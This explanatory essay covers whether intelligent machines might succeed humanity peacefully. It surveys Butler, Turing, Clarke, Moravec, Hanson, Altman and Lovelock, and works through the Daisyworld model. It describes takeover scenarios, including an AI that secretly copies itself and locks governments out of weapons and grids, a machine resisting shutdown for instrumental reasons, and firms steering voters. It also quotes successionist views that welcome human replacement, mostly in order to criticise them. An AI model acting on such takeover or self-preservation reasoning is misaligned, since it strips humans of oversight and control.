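# How intelligent machines might succeed humanity, and whether the succession would be peaceful

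## What it means for machines to succeed humanity, and what "peaceful" could mean

Machine succession is the idea that machines could take humanity's place as the beings that decide what happens on Earth. Writers have discussed it since the 1860s, at first as a half-serious extension of Darwin's theory of evolution and later, once computers existed, as a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). Some welcome the prospect, and others think it the worst thing that could happen to humanity. They also disagree about whether the change would be violent, partly because they use "succession" for several different events and "peaceful" for several different conditions.

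### What counts as succession

Succession is the lasting transfer from humans to machines of the power to decide what happens on Earth, whether or not humans survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for discussing "losing control" to AI at length without first establishing what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In its example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. Control in this sense comes in levels. The owner of a delivery firm who lets software choose the routes has given up a low-level decision but kept the higher-level one of whether to run a delivery firm at all. Succession concerns the highest-level decisions, such as what gets built, who gets fed, which laws hold and whether the machines stay switched on.

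Chin and colleagues also observe that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If faulty logistics software wrecked the world's food supply and nobody could repair it, humanity would have lost a great deal of control, but this would not be succession because no machine would have gained control.

Automation is also different from succession. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Members of one camp, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to do some or nearly all of the work people now do, while people remain consumers and owners of capital. A container port with driverless cranes and no dockers would be an example. Humans still control the port as long as its owners or the city can close it, sell it or change its purpose.

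Human extinction and machine succession can each happen without the other. An asteroid or an engineered plague might kill every human and leave no machine able to keep a power station running. Machines could also govern a large, well-fed human population for centuries.

Machines might succeed humanity through takeover, which means seizing control against human resistance or without human knowledge. An AI system that secretly copied itself onto servers around the world and then locked governments out of their own weapons and power grids would have carried out a takeover. If engineers regained control a month later, it would not count as a succession, because the transfer did not last. A parliament that irrevocably handed its powers to machines by an open vote would contribute to a succession without a takeover. A human group might also seize power with the help of obedient machines. Amadori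 and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others, with its operators still in command of the system. Billions of people could lose their say in that world, but humans would still make the decisions.

### The machines and their goals

Most modern writing on the subject assumes that machines will reach artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Amadori and colleagues report that some experts use the term for a system that surpasses the brightest human minds, and others for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters if there is a conflict,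 because a machine that could outthink any individual might still have trouble with eight billion people who cooperate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the term "superintelligence", distinguished three kinds: a mind that is superior because it runs faster, one that consists of many human-level minds working as a network, and one that thinks better. On speed, he noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher, but a processor cycle is not equivalent to a thought, so the ratio does not measure relative intelligence.

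A machine's capability does not determine what it would do. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals agree with human interests, and a very capable system can be badly aligned. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to seek resources, power and its own survival. In Bostrom's example, a machine built solely to make paperclips has a reason to acquire metal and energy, because it could then make more paperclips. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would end production. It could do both without hating humans or wanting power for its own sake. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the general conclusion. He argues that natural selection gave humans their drives for dominance and resources, and that a machine with a different origin need not share them.

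Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. It is broader than succession. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2024 discussion in which Bales separates three ways AI might cause it. AI systems may actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement comes close to succession as defined above, while incapacitation could happen even if machines were in charge of very little.

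### Butler, Turing and Clarke

The idea that machines might succeed humanity is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. *Darwin among the Machines* asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as the dominant form of life on earth, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals, with the lever as its first ancestor. He argued that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for animals, so that the pocket watch, for example, might one day drive the clock to extinction. He also argued that machines were developing far faster than animals. People were daily giving them more "self-regulating,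 self-acting power", which Butler thought would become for them what intellect had been for humans.

Butler described a gentle succession in which man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off for it. He argued that machines need people to build, feed and repair them, so the end of mankind would be a disaster for the machines, much as the death of every animal in Great Britain would be for the British. But he acknowledged that the machines' complete dependence would last only until they could reproduce for themselves. Machinery was already helping to make machinery, although he thought the full development very remote. In the closing lines he reversed himself and called for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that anyone who said this was impossible was proving that human servitude had already begun.

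It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that grew partly out of the letter, he denied that he had wanted to make Darwin's theory look absurd. He hinted that his target was another book, one guilty of a "specious misuse of analogy". This hardly shows that he believed the forecast. If anything, it suggests that he regarded the argument about machines as an example of bad reasoning.

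Alan Turing (1951) cited *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible, then considered the consequences. He thought such machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." In another BBC talk that year, he said that humans would feel greatly humbled even if they might keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would come within the next thousand years. Scholars still disagree about his tone. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, described the prediction as comic-strip stuff, while others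 read it as satire with a serious point.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke brought the idea to television. TView's *Horizon* episode guide lists him in "The Knowledge Explosion", broadcast on 21 September 1964, and O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, transcribes a passage from that year that people still quote. Clarke called the computers of the day "complete morons" and expected their descendants to outthink their makers completely. Biological evolution was nearly over, he suspected, and mechanical evolution would run thousands of times faster. Humans had superseded the Neanderthals, he said, and should "regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things". In another recording, PBS's *Sir Arthur C. Clarke's Vision of the Computer-Dominated Future*, he used Butler's phrase "creating our own successors". Clarke's attitude is an early example of successionism, the view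 that succession by machines would be good, or at least acceptable, even if humanity ended.

### Three senses of "peaceful"

Butler's machines rule kindly, Turing left open how control would pass, and Clarke compared the change to the replacement of the Neanderthals, who went extinct. None of them described machines winning a battle. Whether any of this would be peaceful depends on whether "peaceful" means that nobody attacks anybody, that nobody ends up worse off, or that those affected consent.

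The condition about attack is met if neither humans nor machines use or threaten force against the other, whatever else happens.

The condition that nobody be worse off could mean worse off than before the transfer, or worse off than they would have been without it. These comparisons can give different answers if life was already improving or getting worse. Because the condition covers everyone, a succession that made the average person richer but ruined one region would fail it.

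Consent is the most demanding test. People consent to a transfer of power if they understand what they are giving up, could refuse without ruin, and agree anyway. Unanimity among billions of people is unattainable, so anyone who applies this test has to accept a substitute, such as a majority vote, and address how it applies to people not yet born.

An invented case shows how much the conditions can differ. An island of 10,000 people has a single power station of 20 megawatts. The council leases it to a company that AI systems manage entirely, because the company's bid is the cheapest. A few years later it leases out the harbour for the same reason, and then the desalination plant that supplies the island's drinking water. The company's systems spend their earnings on data centres and buy electricity for them at the market price. By the fifteenth year the data centres use 16 of the 20 megawatts.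 Households cannot match the company's bids, so they share the remaining 4 and ration heat and water. The council still meets, but the engineers who used to run the plants have retired or moved away, and if it cancelled the leases the taps would run dry within days. The company's systems now decide what the island builds, what it imports and how many people it can support, and nobody on the island can change that.

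The island has been peaceful in the sense that nobody has attacked or threatened the islanders. But they are plainly worse off, and they did not consent to what happened. Their council approved three leases, each sensible on its own, but nobody ever asked the islanders whether machines should run the island permanently. A child born in the tenth year had no say in any of it. If the same thing happened to the whole planet, the succession would be nonviolent, but most people would be reluctant to call it peaceful without qualification.

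Small changes to the story show that welfare and consent are separate questions. Suppose that the company's systems pay every household enough to live better than before. Nobody is worse off, but nobody has agreed to the transfer either. This is roughly the condition of Butler's domesticated man, whom he describes as "absolutely acquiescent" in his bondage, and acquiescence from people who have no way out is a poor substitute for consent. Butler's standard for "better off" was also loose. He thought that meat-eating had on balance added to the happiness of the lower animals, a total that could rise even though individual animals were killed. Or suppose that the islanders, well informed and free to refuse, vote for the handover, and the gamble leaves them worse off despite their consent.

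Each condition can also hold at one time and fail later. In Butler's scenario, the machines' kindly rule depends on their continuing to need people, so knowing how things stood at the handover would not be enough to judge it.

### Routes to succession

Writers have proposed five routes, which differ in speed and in how much they assume. Amadori and colleagues mention two that end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment: a single superintelligent system that cooperates at first and then suddenly turns hostile, and a gradual surrender of control as AI systems replace humans in economic, political and social roles. The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured machines as humanity's children, who would inherit the world. The scientist James Lovelock expected machines to keep the peace because they, like living things, would need the planet to stay cool. The fifth route is a war between humans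 and machines of similar strength. The speeds in the table cover only the handover, not the years of research before it.

| Route | Assumption it most depends on | Speed | Fate of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The machines carry on something that humans value, and treat their makers well or at least leave them alone | Decades or generations | A comfortable retirement, merger with the machines, or a slow dying-out |
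| Climate-based partnership | Machines need a cool planet, and need living things to keep it cool | Decades, followed by a long coexistence | Survival as junior partners |
| Gradual obsolescence | Institutions look after people only while they need people's work and support | Years to decades | Survival, at least for a time, with shrinking influence and perhaps shrinking means |
| War | The two sides are close enough in strength to fight, and cannot trust each other to keep a deal | Months to years of fighting | Heavy losses; defeat brings subjugation or death, and victory prevents the succession |
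| Sudden takeover | A badly aligned system gains an overwhelming advantage before anyone can stop it | Possibly hours or days, after hidden preparation | Death or permanent subjugation |

A real succession could mix these routes. Machines might replace people in running power grids and armies over thirty years, then seize the remaining control in a week. An account of only one stage would misdescribe the succession.

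## Machines as descendants who inherit from humanity

Inheritance is the gentlest of the five routes, at least in its early stages, and Moravec worked it out in the most detail. He spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot to cross a room. By 1979 his robot could travel 90 feet in five hours, and it succeeded three times out of four. He still expected robots to match human beings within decades and then replace them, and he thought people should be glad of it. He argued this in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in essays and interviews between them.

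In the excerpts from *Mind Children* on organism.earth, Moravec observes that humans depend on culture as well as genes. Culture still needs people to carry it, but machines carry more of it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". He calls this a "genetic takeover", although it could happen without anyone seizing power. He regards the machines as humanity's "artificial progeny" because they would carry on human culture.

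### A pension from birth

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that general-purpose robots would have the competence of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, a mammal by 2020, a primate by 2030 and a human by 2040. No general-purpose robot with a reptile's competence was on sale in 2010, but his argument depends more on the order of events than on the dates.

As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people can still earn a living by serving and amusing one another. This works only while people with an income from those industries buy these services, since robots do not buy them. When the last human workers leave those industries, money accumulates in the firms and stops reaching everyone else. Moravec describes a "ridiculous extreme" in which robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

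Some money would still reach people through ownership. A firm can replace a worker with something cheaper, but under present law shareholders keep their stake until they choose to sell. The likely result would be a small class of hereditary owners and a large class of people who live by pleasing them, which Moravec compared to feudal society. He expected the majority to vote to end it. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec himself suggested taxing the robot firms, paying out the money as pensions, and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. The law would have to keep protecting shareholders and collecting corporate tax, as it does now, and also support everyone for life out of firms that employ no one.

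By about 2050, in this scenario, the firms plan, negotiate and do research better than any person, and human voters still have to control them. Moravec would let only humans vote, and he would align the machines by building the law into their goals. In each firm, powerful software would work out the consequences of every possible plan, and a much simpler module would score those consequences as good or bad. The scoring module would contain perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions. A firm built this way would have no desire to cheat, though Moravec expected some "creative interpretations" and a period of tuning. If a rogue firm appeared anyway, police clauses would oblige the others to withhold services from it or use force, and antitrust clauses would make overgrown firms split up.

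Moravec's evidence that people could live well like this comes partly from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil revenue and foreign labour gave citizens free health care and undemanding jobs within a generation. The comparison supports his claim that people can be content without hard work. It is not evidence that they could stay in charge of machines cleverer than they are, because an oil field has no plans of its own.

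Moravec's own forecast gives reason to doubt that they could. Firms competing for jaded human customers would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology, and he expects them to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the firms' taxes and adjust their laws. Communities that tax too heavily would also drive the firms elsewhere. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on the second book, describes firms that people own "only nominally" and reports Moravec's musing that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets. If the firms could reliably get the election results they wanted, the succession would already have happened, even if elections continued.

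### The move into space

High taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push the firms' research into space, where energy is plentiful and accidents would harm nobody. Moravec imagines a small "seed" colony landing on an asteroid and growing to almost any size using local material. As long as the parent firm survives, its laws and its customers on Earth still constrain the colony. If the parent fails, the colony has no customers, taxes or human supervisors, and its built-in laws constrain it less and less as it redesigns itself.

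People could leave as well. Anyone who wanted to grow beyond broad human limits would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space. Moravec calls the emigrants and the orphaned companies "Exes". The law would have to keep freely growing superintelligence away from Earth, and then protect Earth from whatever it becomes. He suggests extending the police clauses to planetary defence.

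In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Platt called the system of corporate laws fundamentally unstable. Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how well people crafted the machines and their laws. He then described the orphaned colonies converting all nearby matter into machinery and spreading towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

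The inheritance route, as its main author, Moravec, describes it, ends in a takeover. For perhaps a century nobody attacks anybody and people live better than ever. They consent to the pension, and arguably to the machines that fund it, but nobody asks them whether they accept being overrun by the remains of bankrupt companies. Even if that last stage were painless, it would not be peaceful in any of the three senses. Moravec offered the consolation that the machines would re-create human civilisation in simulation, down to the atom. The only reasons he gave for counting on this were their likely curiosity about their origins and the few resources it would take. He also rejected the word "demise", arguing that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

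### Hanson's descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the comparison with children is literally true. In July 2026, in his Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argued that evolved things are reliably wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even very different ones. If future AIs are descendants, people who regard them as an invading tribe are wrongly responding to them as rivals.

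Hanson's argument rests on a broad definition of "descendant" from the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. Genes are one way to pass on this resemblance, and culture is another. A novelist who inspires other novelists has descendants in this sense. Technically, so does someone who kicks a pebble that knocks other pebbles the same way, although that lineage shares little with its founder and soon ends. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many features, need support, do little harm to other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely under many conditions. In his view, advanced AIs would qualify because they are absorbing nearly all the human culture they can.

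A reader commented under the post that applying a word to AIs does not make people feel about them as they do about their children. Hanson can answer that feelings which track only DNA are themselves a product of evolution, and that DNA was, as he puts it, "a temporary choice". But this gives someone who loves her actual children no reason to change her mind. Hanson's criteria also include harmlessness to other descendants, including human children. An AI that threatened them would score badly, so whether AIs deserve indulgence depends partly on whether they would be peaceful.

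Another gap in Hanson's argument is that both habits concern how the older party treats the newer one. They might explain why humans would be kind to machines, but in a succession the machines end up with the power, and Hanson names no equally robust habit of kindness towards ancestors.

### Law before values

In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson had proposed protecting the ancestors through law instead. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. A workshop of experts would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed that law matters most.

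Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want people they liked, good things to buy, and safety from theft and violence. Few would look for sickly inhabitants or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. While robots are still roughly as capable as humans, Hanson argues, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, because those who can get what they want by trade need not agree on much else. Later, when robots are vastly more capable, humans would be like someone choosing a country to retire in, with little to sell and mostly needing the locals to respect their property. If robots applied the same law to humans as to each other, humans could use their "retirement income" to live comfortably in a very rich world.

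Moravec wants the machines to obey human voters and keep paying whatever tax those voters set, whereas Hanson wants them only to leave human property alone. The difference matters most to people who own nothing when the machines take over, since a law against theft would give them no income. They would need something like Moravec's tax or Albus's stock beforehand. Humanity would also be unable to go back if the arrangement disappointed it, as someone who retires abroad usually can.

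### Merging with the machines

Some people would rather become machines than depend on them. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, complained that a long life would lose much of its point if he had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He doubted that genetic engineering would be enough to keep up, because improved humans would still be made of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. He preferred to move the mind into a machine. In one version, which Platt recounts, a robot surgeon works down through a conscious patient's brain, simulating each layer before removing it, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

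Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, made a different case for joining with machines in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one of them can be. He therefore thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that humans will struggle to keep control of the world unless they fuse with machines.

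Altman used the word "merge" loosely, writing that it could mean electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Someone who befriends a chatbot does not become part machine, so if chatbots end up making the decisions, machines have succeeded humans without any merger. With electrodes, the outcome depends on whether the human part or the machine part makes the decisions. If the machine part did nearly all the thinking and the human part nearly always agreed, the merged person would be a machine successor that looked human.

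Uploading means copying a mind into software, which raises the question of whether the result is the same person. If it is, the people who held power before uploading still hold it afterwards, in new bodies, and humanity has in a sense inherited from itself. But the original person may continue to exist after the copy is made, so she might live alongside a machine that shares her memories, such as buying her house. Moravec foresaw this and suggested letting one copy of a person emigrate to space while another, psychologically modified to prefer staying, remained on Earth.

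People who did not upload would have to compete with those who did. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that cheap "ems", his name for uploaded minds, could replace everybody in every job. The ems' human origin would do little to help the biological humans they put out of work. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds and who would get in, and expects the rich to shut everyone else out. Ownership would matter even to those who got in, because whoever owned the hardware could shut them off. The article also argues that uploaded people would differ so much from biological humans that they would be a new species, and Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that the outcome Altman considers good would itself mean human extinction.

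For merging to remove the conflict that Altman feared, therefore, nearly everyone must join and those who join must stay on good terms. Humans have been a single species throughout recorded history and have fought one another for most of it. According to The Nation, Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them", which is a more modest aim than the one in his 2017 post.

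### Successors as insurance

Moravec also had a practical argument for successors, and for people changing themselves into something tougher. An ice age, an unstable sun, an incurable disease or a large comet might make Earth uninhabitable. "Sooner or later," he told Platt, "something big will come along that we cannot deal with." Beings that did not need air or a mild climate could survive it and carry on what humanity had started.

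Machine successors built as insurance against human extinction would not save the people who built them, unless those people had become machines themselves. The machines might also end humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, that the machines would certainly survive it, and that if no disaster came there would be a 5 per cent chance of the machines ending humanity. Without machines, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and otherwise nothing is left. With them, humanity's chance falls by 4.5 points to 85.5 per cent, and there is a 14.5 per cent chance of a world of machines alone. Building them is therefore worthwhile only for someone who values a world of machines alone at more than about 31 per cent of a world with people in it (4.5 divided by 14.5).

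Machine successors that stayed switched off unless humanity died out would be less dangerous, because they would never share the planet with living people. Most scenarios in which machines inherit from humanity lack this safeguard.

### Heirs who do not wait

Human children mostly inherit when their parents die. In an article for Scientific American, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noted that natural selection may favour offspring that do not have to compete with living parents. The Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves, but lives twice as long if a certain gland is removed. Minsky counted humans and elephants, whose young learn a great deal, as exceptions. Machines, by contrast, would compete with living people for electricity, land and metal, and nobody expects those people to die to make room. Moravec proposed separating the two in space, but in his own story this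 worked only until the machines came back.

Children also spend many years smaller and weaker than the adults who raise them, and by the time they could overpower their parents, most have no wish to. Machines get an upbringing of a kind. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's claim about cultural inheritance, and developers can correct one generation of systems before building the next. But a new system could be far stronger than its predecessors from the first day it is used, and the good behaviour of weaker systems might not carry over to it.

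Hanson answers the problem of timing by saying that future AIs do not exist yet: "Today, future AIs are our descendants, not co-existing rivals." This is true of any AI not yet built. But if powerful AIs arrive within a few decades, many people now alive will share the world with them. The AIs would then be both descendants and rivals, and Hanson's two habits would conflict.

Hanson's argument about law gives him a better reply. Human generations overlap too. Young adults compete with their elders for houses and jobs, and could easily rob most eighty-year-olds, yet the old generally keep their savings. Affection explains some of this, and law explains much of the rest. Young people also have a selfish reason to support that law, since they expect to need its protection when they are old. Machines don't expect to become old humans, so they would need a different reason to respect human property.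 Hanson's is that they would rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Guive adds in *The case for AI property rights* that machines that robbed humans would each have to fear being robbed next.

The case for a peaceful succession therefore depends on the assumption that machines could not, or would not, have one law for themselves and another for people. If they could, and had nothing to lose by it, being their ancestors would not protect humans.

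## Lovelock's argument that the planet's climate will keep the peace

James Lovelock argued that intelligent machines would have a reason to spare people because both would need a cool planet. This reason doesn't depend on family feeling or law. Lovelock, who died in 2022, was a British chemist and inventor best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth's conditions suitable for life. He applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *Novacene*, published in July 2019, the month he turned 100. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Appleyard describes spending three months shortening and organising the text after it had baffled the publisher. He wondered at first whether Lovelock was deranged, but then saw the point.

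The Novacene is Lovelock's name for the age in which machines replace humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. He called the machines "cyborgs", although he meant beings made entirely of engineered materials. They would descend from today's AI and design themselves. He expected them to think and act about 10,000 times faster than people, and estimated that people are faster than plants by the same factor.

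### The argument step by step

Two extracts from the book, in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020) and in Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene* (2019), contain nearly the whole argument. It has six steps:

1. The Sun is growing hotter, and its heat will eventually threaten everything that lives on Earth.
2. Living things keep Earth cool, largely by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air.
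3. Electronic beings could not live on an Earth hotter than about 50 °C, which is also roughly the limit for organic life.
4. They will therefore want to keep the planet cool, and they will see that organic life is the available means of doing so.
5. Humans are part of that organic life.
6. Because the machines need humans, they will not fight or exterminate them.

Lovelock concluded that "Gaia will keep the peace." Moravec wanted to build the law into machines' goals, but Lovelock thought such rules were unnecessary because self-interest would make the cyborgs "eager to maintain our species as collaborators".

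Lovelock claimed only that the cyborgs would need organic life "initially at least". Later they might wonder why they should stay on a planet with so much water and oxygen, which are useless to them. According to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, he also considered that they might replace plants with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen in the air. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote, and he did not expect the cyborgs to grieve over humans. Appleyard reports that the age would last about a century, while Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports a billion years or so. Neither figure is an estimate of how long the collaboration would last.

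Even the early period would be peaceful only in the sense that cyborgs would not attack people, who might live comfortably. Lovelock suggested that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens displays plants to Londoners. A plant at Kew has water, warmth and protection from pests, and may well do better than it would in the wild, but the gardeners decide where it grows and when to dig it up. Lovelock found negotiations between humans and cyborgs "almost impossible to imagine", so his account leaves no room for human consent.

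### How daisies can regulate a planet

Lovelock's argument depends heavily on the claim that living things keep Earth cool. The biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected in the early 1980s that organisms neither know nor care about the planet's temperature. According to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), Lovelock invented the model of that name to show that organisms could regulate the temperature without foresight or planning.

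Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, set out the mathematics. Daisyworld is a cloudless planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground does, and white daisies reflect more. Let b and w be the shares of the planet that black and white daisies cover, and let x = 1 − b − w be the share of bare ground. The black daisies' share changes at the rate

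db/dt = b(xβ − 0.3)

and the white daisies follow the same rule with w in place of b. The number 0.3 is the death rate, and β is the growth rate, which depends on the local temperature Tₗ in degrees Celsius:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − Tₗ)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. The planet's albedo, the fraction of sunlight that it reflects, is an average over its surface:

A = 0.25b + 0.5x + 0.75w

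Its mean temperature Tₚ follows from the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates:

917 × L × (1 − A) = σ(Tₚ + 273)⁴

Here L is the brightness of the sun relative to a standard value, 917 is the incoming sunlight in watts per square metre when L is 1, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Finally, a patch of daisies with albedo a is warmer or cooler than the planet as a whole:

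Tₗ = Tₚ + 20(A − a)

In these equations, black patches are 10 °C warmer than white ones. The two kinds of daisy can coexist steadily only if they grow equally fast, which requires their temperatures to be equally far from 22.5 °C, so black patches settle at 27.5 °C and white patches at 17.5 °C. With L at 1, white daisies cover about 40 per cent of the planet and black daisies 27 per cent, and the mean temperature is 21.8 °C. Without life, it would be 26.9 °C.

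If the sun brightens by 10 per cent, the planet warms to about 29 °C before the daisies can respond. Black patches reach nearly 35 °C, which cuts the black daisies' growth rate to 0.52, and they die faster than they spread. White patches reach only about 25 °C, close to the ideal, so white daisies take over some of the ground. The planet then reflects more light and cools. It settles at a mean temperature of 20.9 °C, with white daisies on about 50 per cent of the surface and black daisies on 18 per cent. The lifeless planet would warm from 26.9 to 34.1 °C with the same brightening.

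Daisyworld thus ends up slightly cooler than it was before the sun brightened. Watson and Lovelock proved that this happens whenever both kinds of daisy survive. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* points out that the daisies moderate the temperature but don't hold it at the best value for growth. With these settings, black daisies die out when the sun reaches about 1.36 times its standard brightness, and white daisies survive alone up to about 1.56 times. Beyond that they die too, regulation ends, and the planet jumps from about 31 °C to 62 °C.

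In a variant of the model in the same paper, Watson and Lovelock added white clouds that formed only over black daisies, so that both kinds of daisy cooled the planet. The black daisies were still warmer than the white ones, which gave them an advantage in the cool conditions, and they drove the white ones to extinction. The planet went on regulating its temperature. Watson and Lovelock commented that "the worst that can happen is that we lose the less well-adapted species". This bears directly on Lovelock's later claim about peace, because the climate could stay regulated even if humans were the less well-adapted species and died out.

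### The dispute over Gaia

Watson and Lovelock warned that they were modelling a fictional world, and called extrapolation to Earth "rather tenuous". But they did suggest one way the model might apply to Earth. If life as a whole removes carbon dioxide from the air, and cold reduces the amount of life, then a colder Earth would lose less carbon dioxide and warm up again.

Evolutionary biologists object that the daisies are an unusually convenient case. A white daisy cools both its own patch and the planet, so the trait that helps the daisy also helps regulate the climate. For most organisms, the two benefits don't coincide. A microbe that gives off a greenhouse gas gains nothing locally from the gas's effect on global temperature, and natural selection will favour the microbe whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

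The Earth scientist James Kirchner pressed this objection in 2002. He argued that living things produce destabilising feedbacks as well as stabilising ones (warmer soils, for example, release more carbon dioxide) and that natural selection can favour either. He also explained why the environment might look made for life even if it were not. Organisms adapt to the conditions they find, so those conditions will always seem to suit the survivors.

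The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell compared the hypothesis with the geological record in *On Gaia* (2013) and concluded that it fails. Earth's climate has swung widely, and in his view the ice ages were too cold to be good for life in general. In a 2020 study he simulated 100,000 planets with randomly chosen climate feedbacks, running each 100 times, with each run covering three billion years. About 9 per cent stayed habitable in at least one run, and most of these failed far more often than they succeeded. On this evidence, luck played a large part in keeping Earth habitable for so long.

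In reply, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that if the daisies' effect on temperature can mutate, natural selection can create regulation and widen its range over time. Other defenders have tried to explain how a planet could acquire a useful trait without competing against other planets. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, a 2026 paper, treats Daisyworld's albedo as a selected feature because, under a hot sun, reflective states last longer than dark ones, but it concedes that this view adds little to the existing analysis.

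Watson himself later moved away from Lovelock's position. According to the London Review of Books, he suggested that complex life could not have evolved on a planet without a long period of stable climate. If so, anyone able to study Earth's history was bound to find stability in it, whatever the cause, so past stability is poor evidence that life will keep the climate stable in future.

Much of this criticism leaves Lovelock's argument about machines intact, because the argument depends only on the weaker claim that Earth would be considerably hotter without living things. Kirchner and Tyrrell do not deny that life affects the climate, which Earth system scientists now take for granted. But if the critics are right that forests and plankton regulate the climate unreliably, machines that depended on them would have a strong reason to build a backup, and would then need the forests and plankton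 less.

### What machines would need

The shared limit of 50 °C aligns the interests of humans and machines less than Lovelock supposed. He thought electronic life might in theory withstand 200 °C, but he put its limit on Earth at 50 °C because a hotter ocean planet would become too corrosive for it. That limit is not firm for plants either. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a study that sets their upper limit at 338 kelvin (65 °C), because one grass survives at that temperature near hot springs with the help of a fungus.

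Even if humans and machines share an upper temperature limit, they could want very different temperatures below it. Machines that kept the planet cool for their own purposes would not necessarily keep it comfortable for humans. A planet averaging 30 °C, about 15 °C warmer than today, would ruin much of the world's farming and make large regions deadly in summer, while machines with good cooling could keep working. A severe ice age would make computers easier to cool but might starve most people.

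The brightening Sun is also a weak motive because its output rises by only about 1 per cent every 100 million years. Earth absorbs an average of around 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so 10,000 years of brightening adds about 0.00024 watts per square metre. To cyborgs running at 10,000 times human speed, 100 million years would feel like a trillion. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Powell (2019) asked Lovelock whether the cyborgs would find a way to survive the Sun's heat. Lovelock partly recognised the problem, replying that so distant a future would seem an eternity to them and that they might not worry about it.

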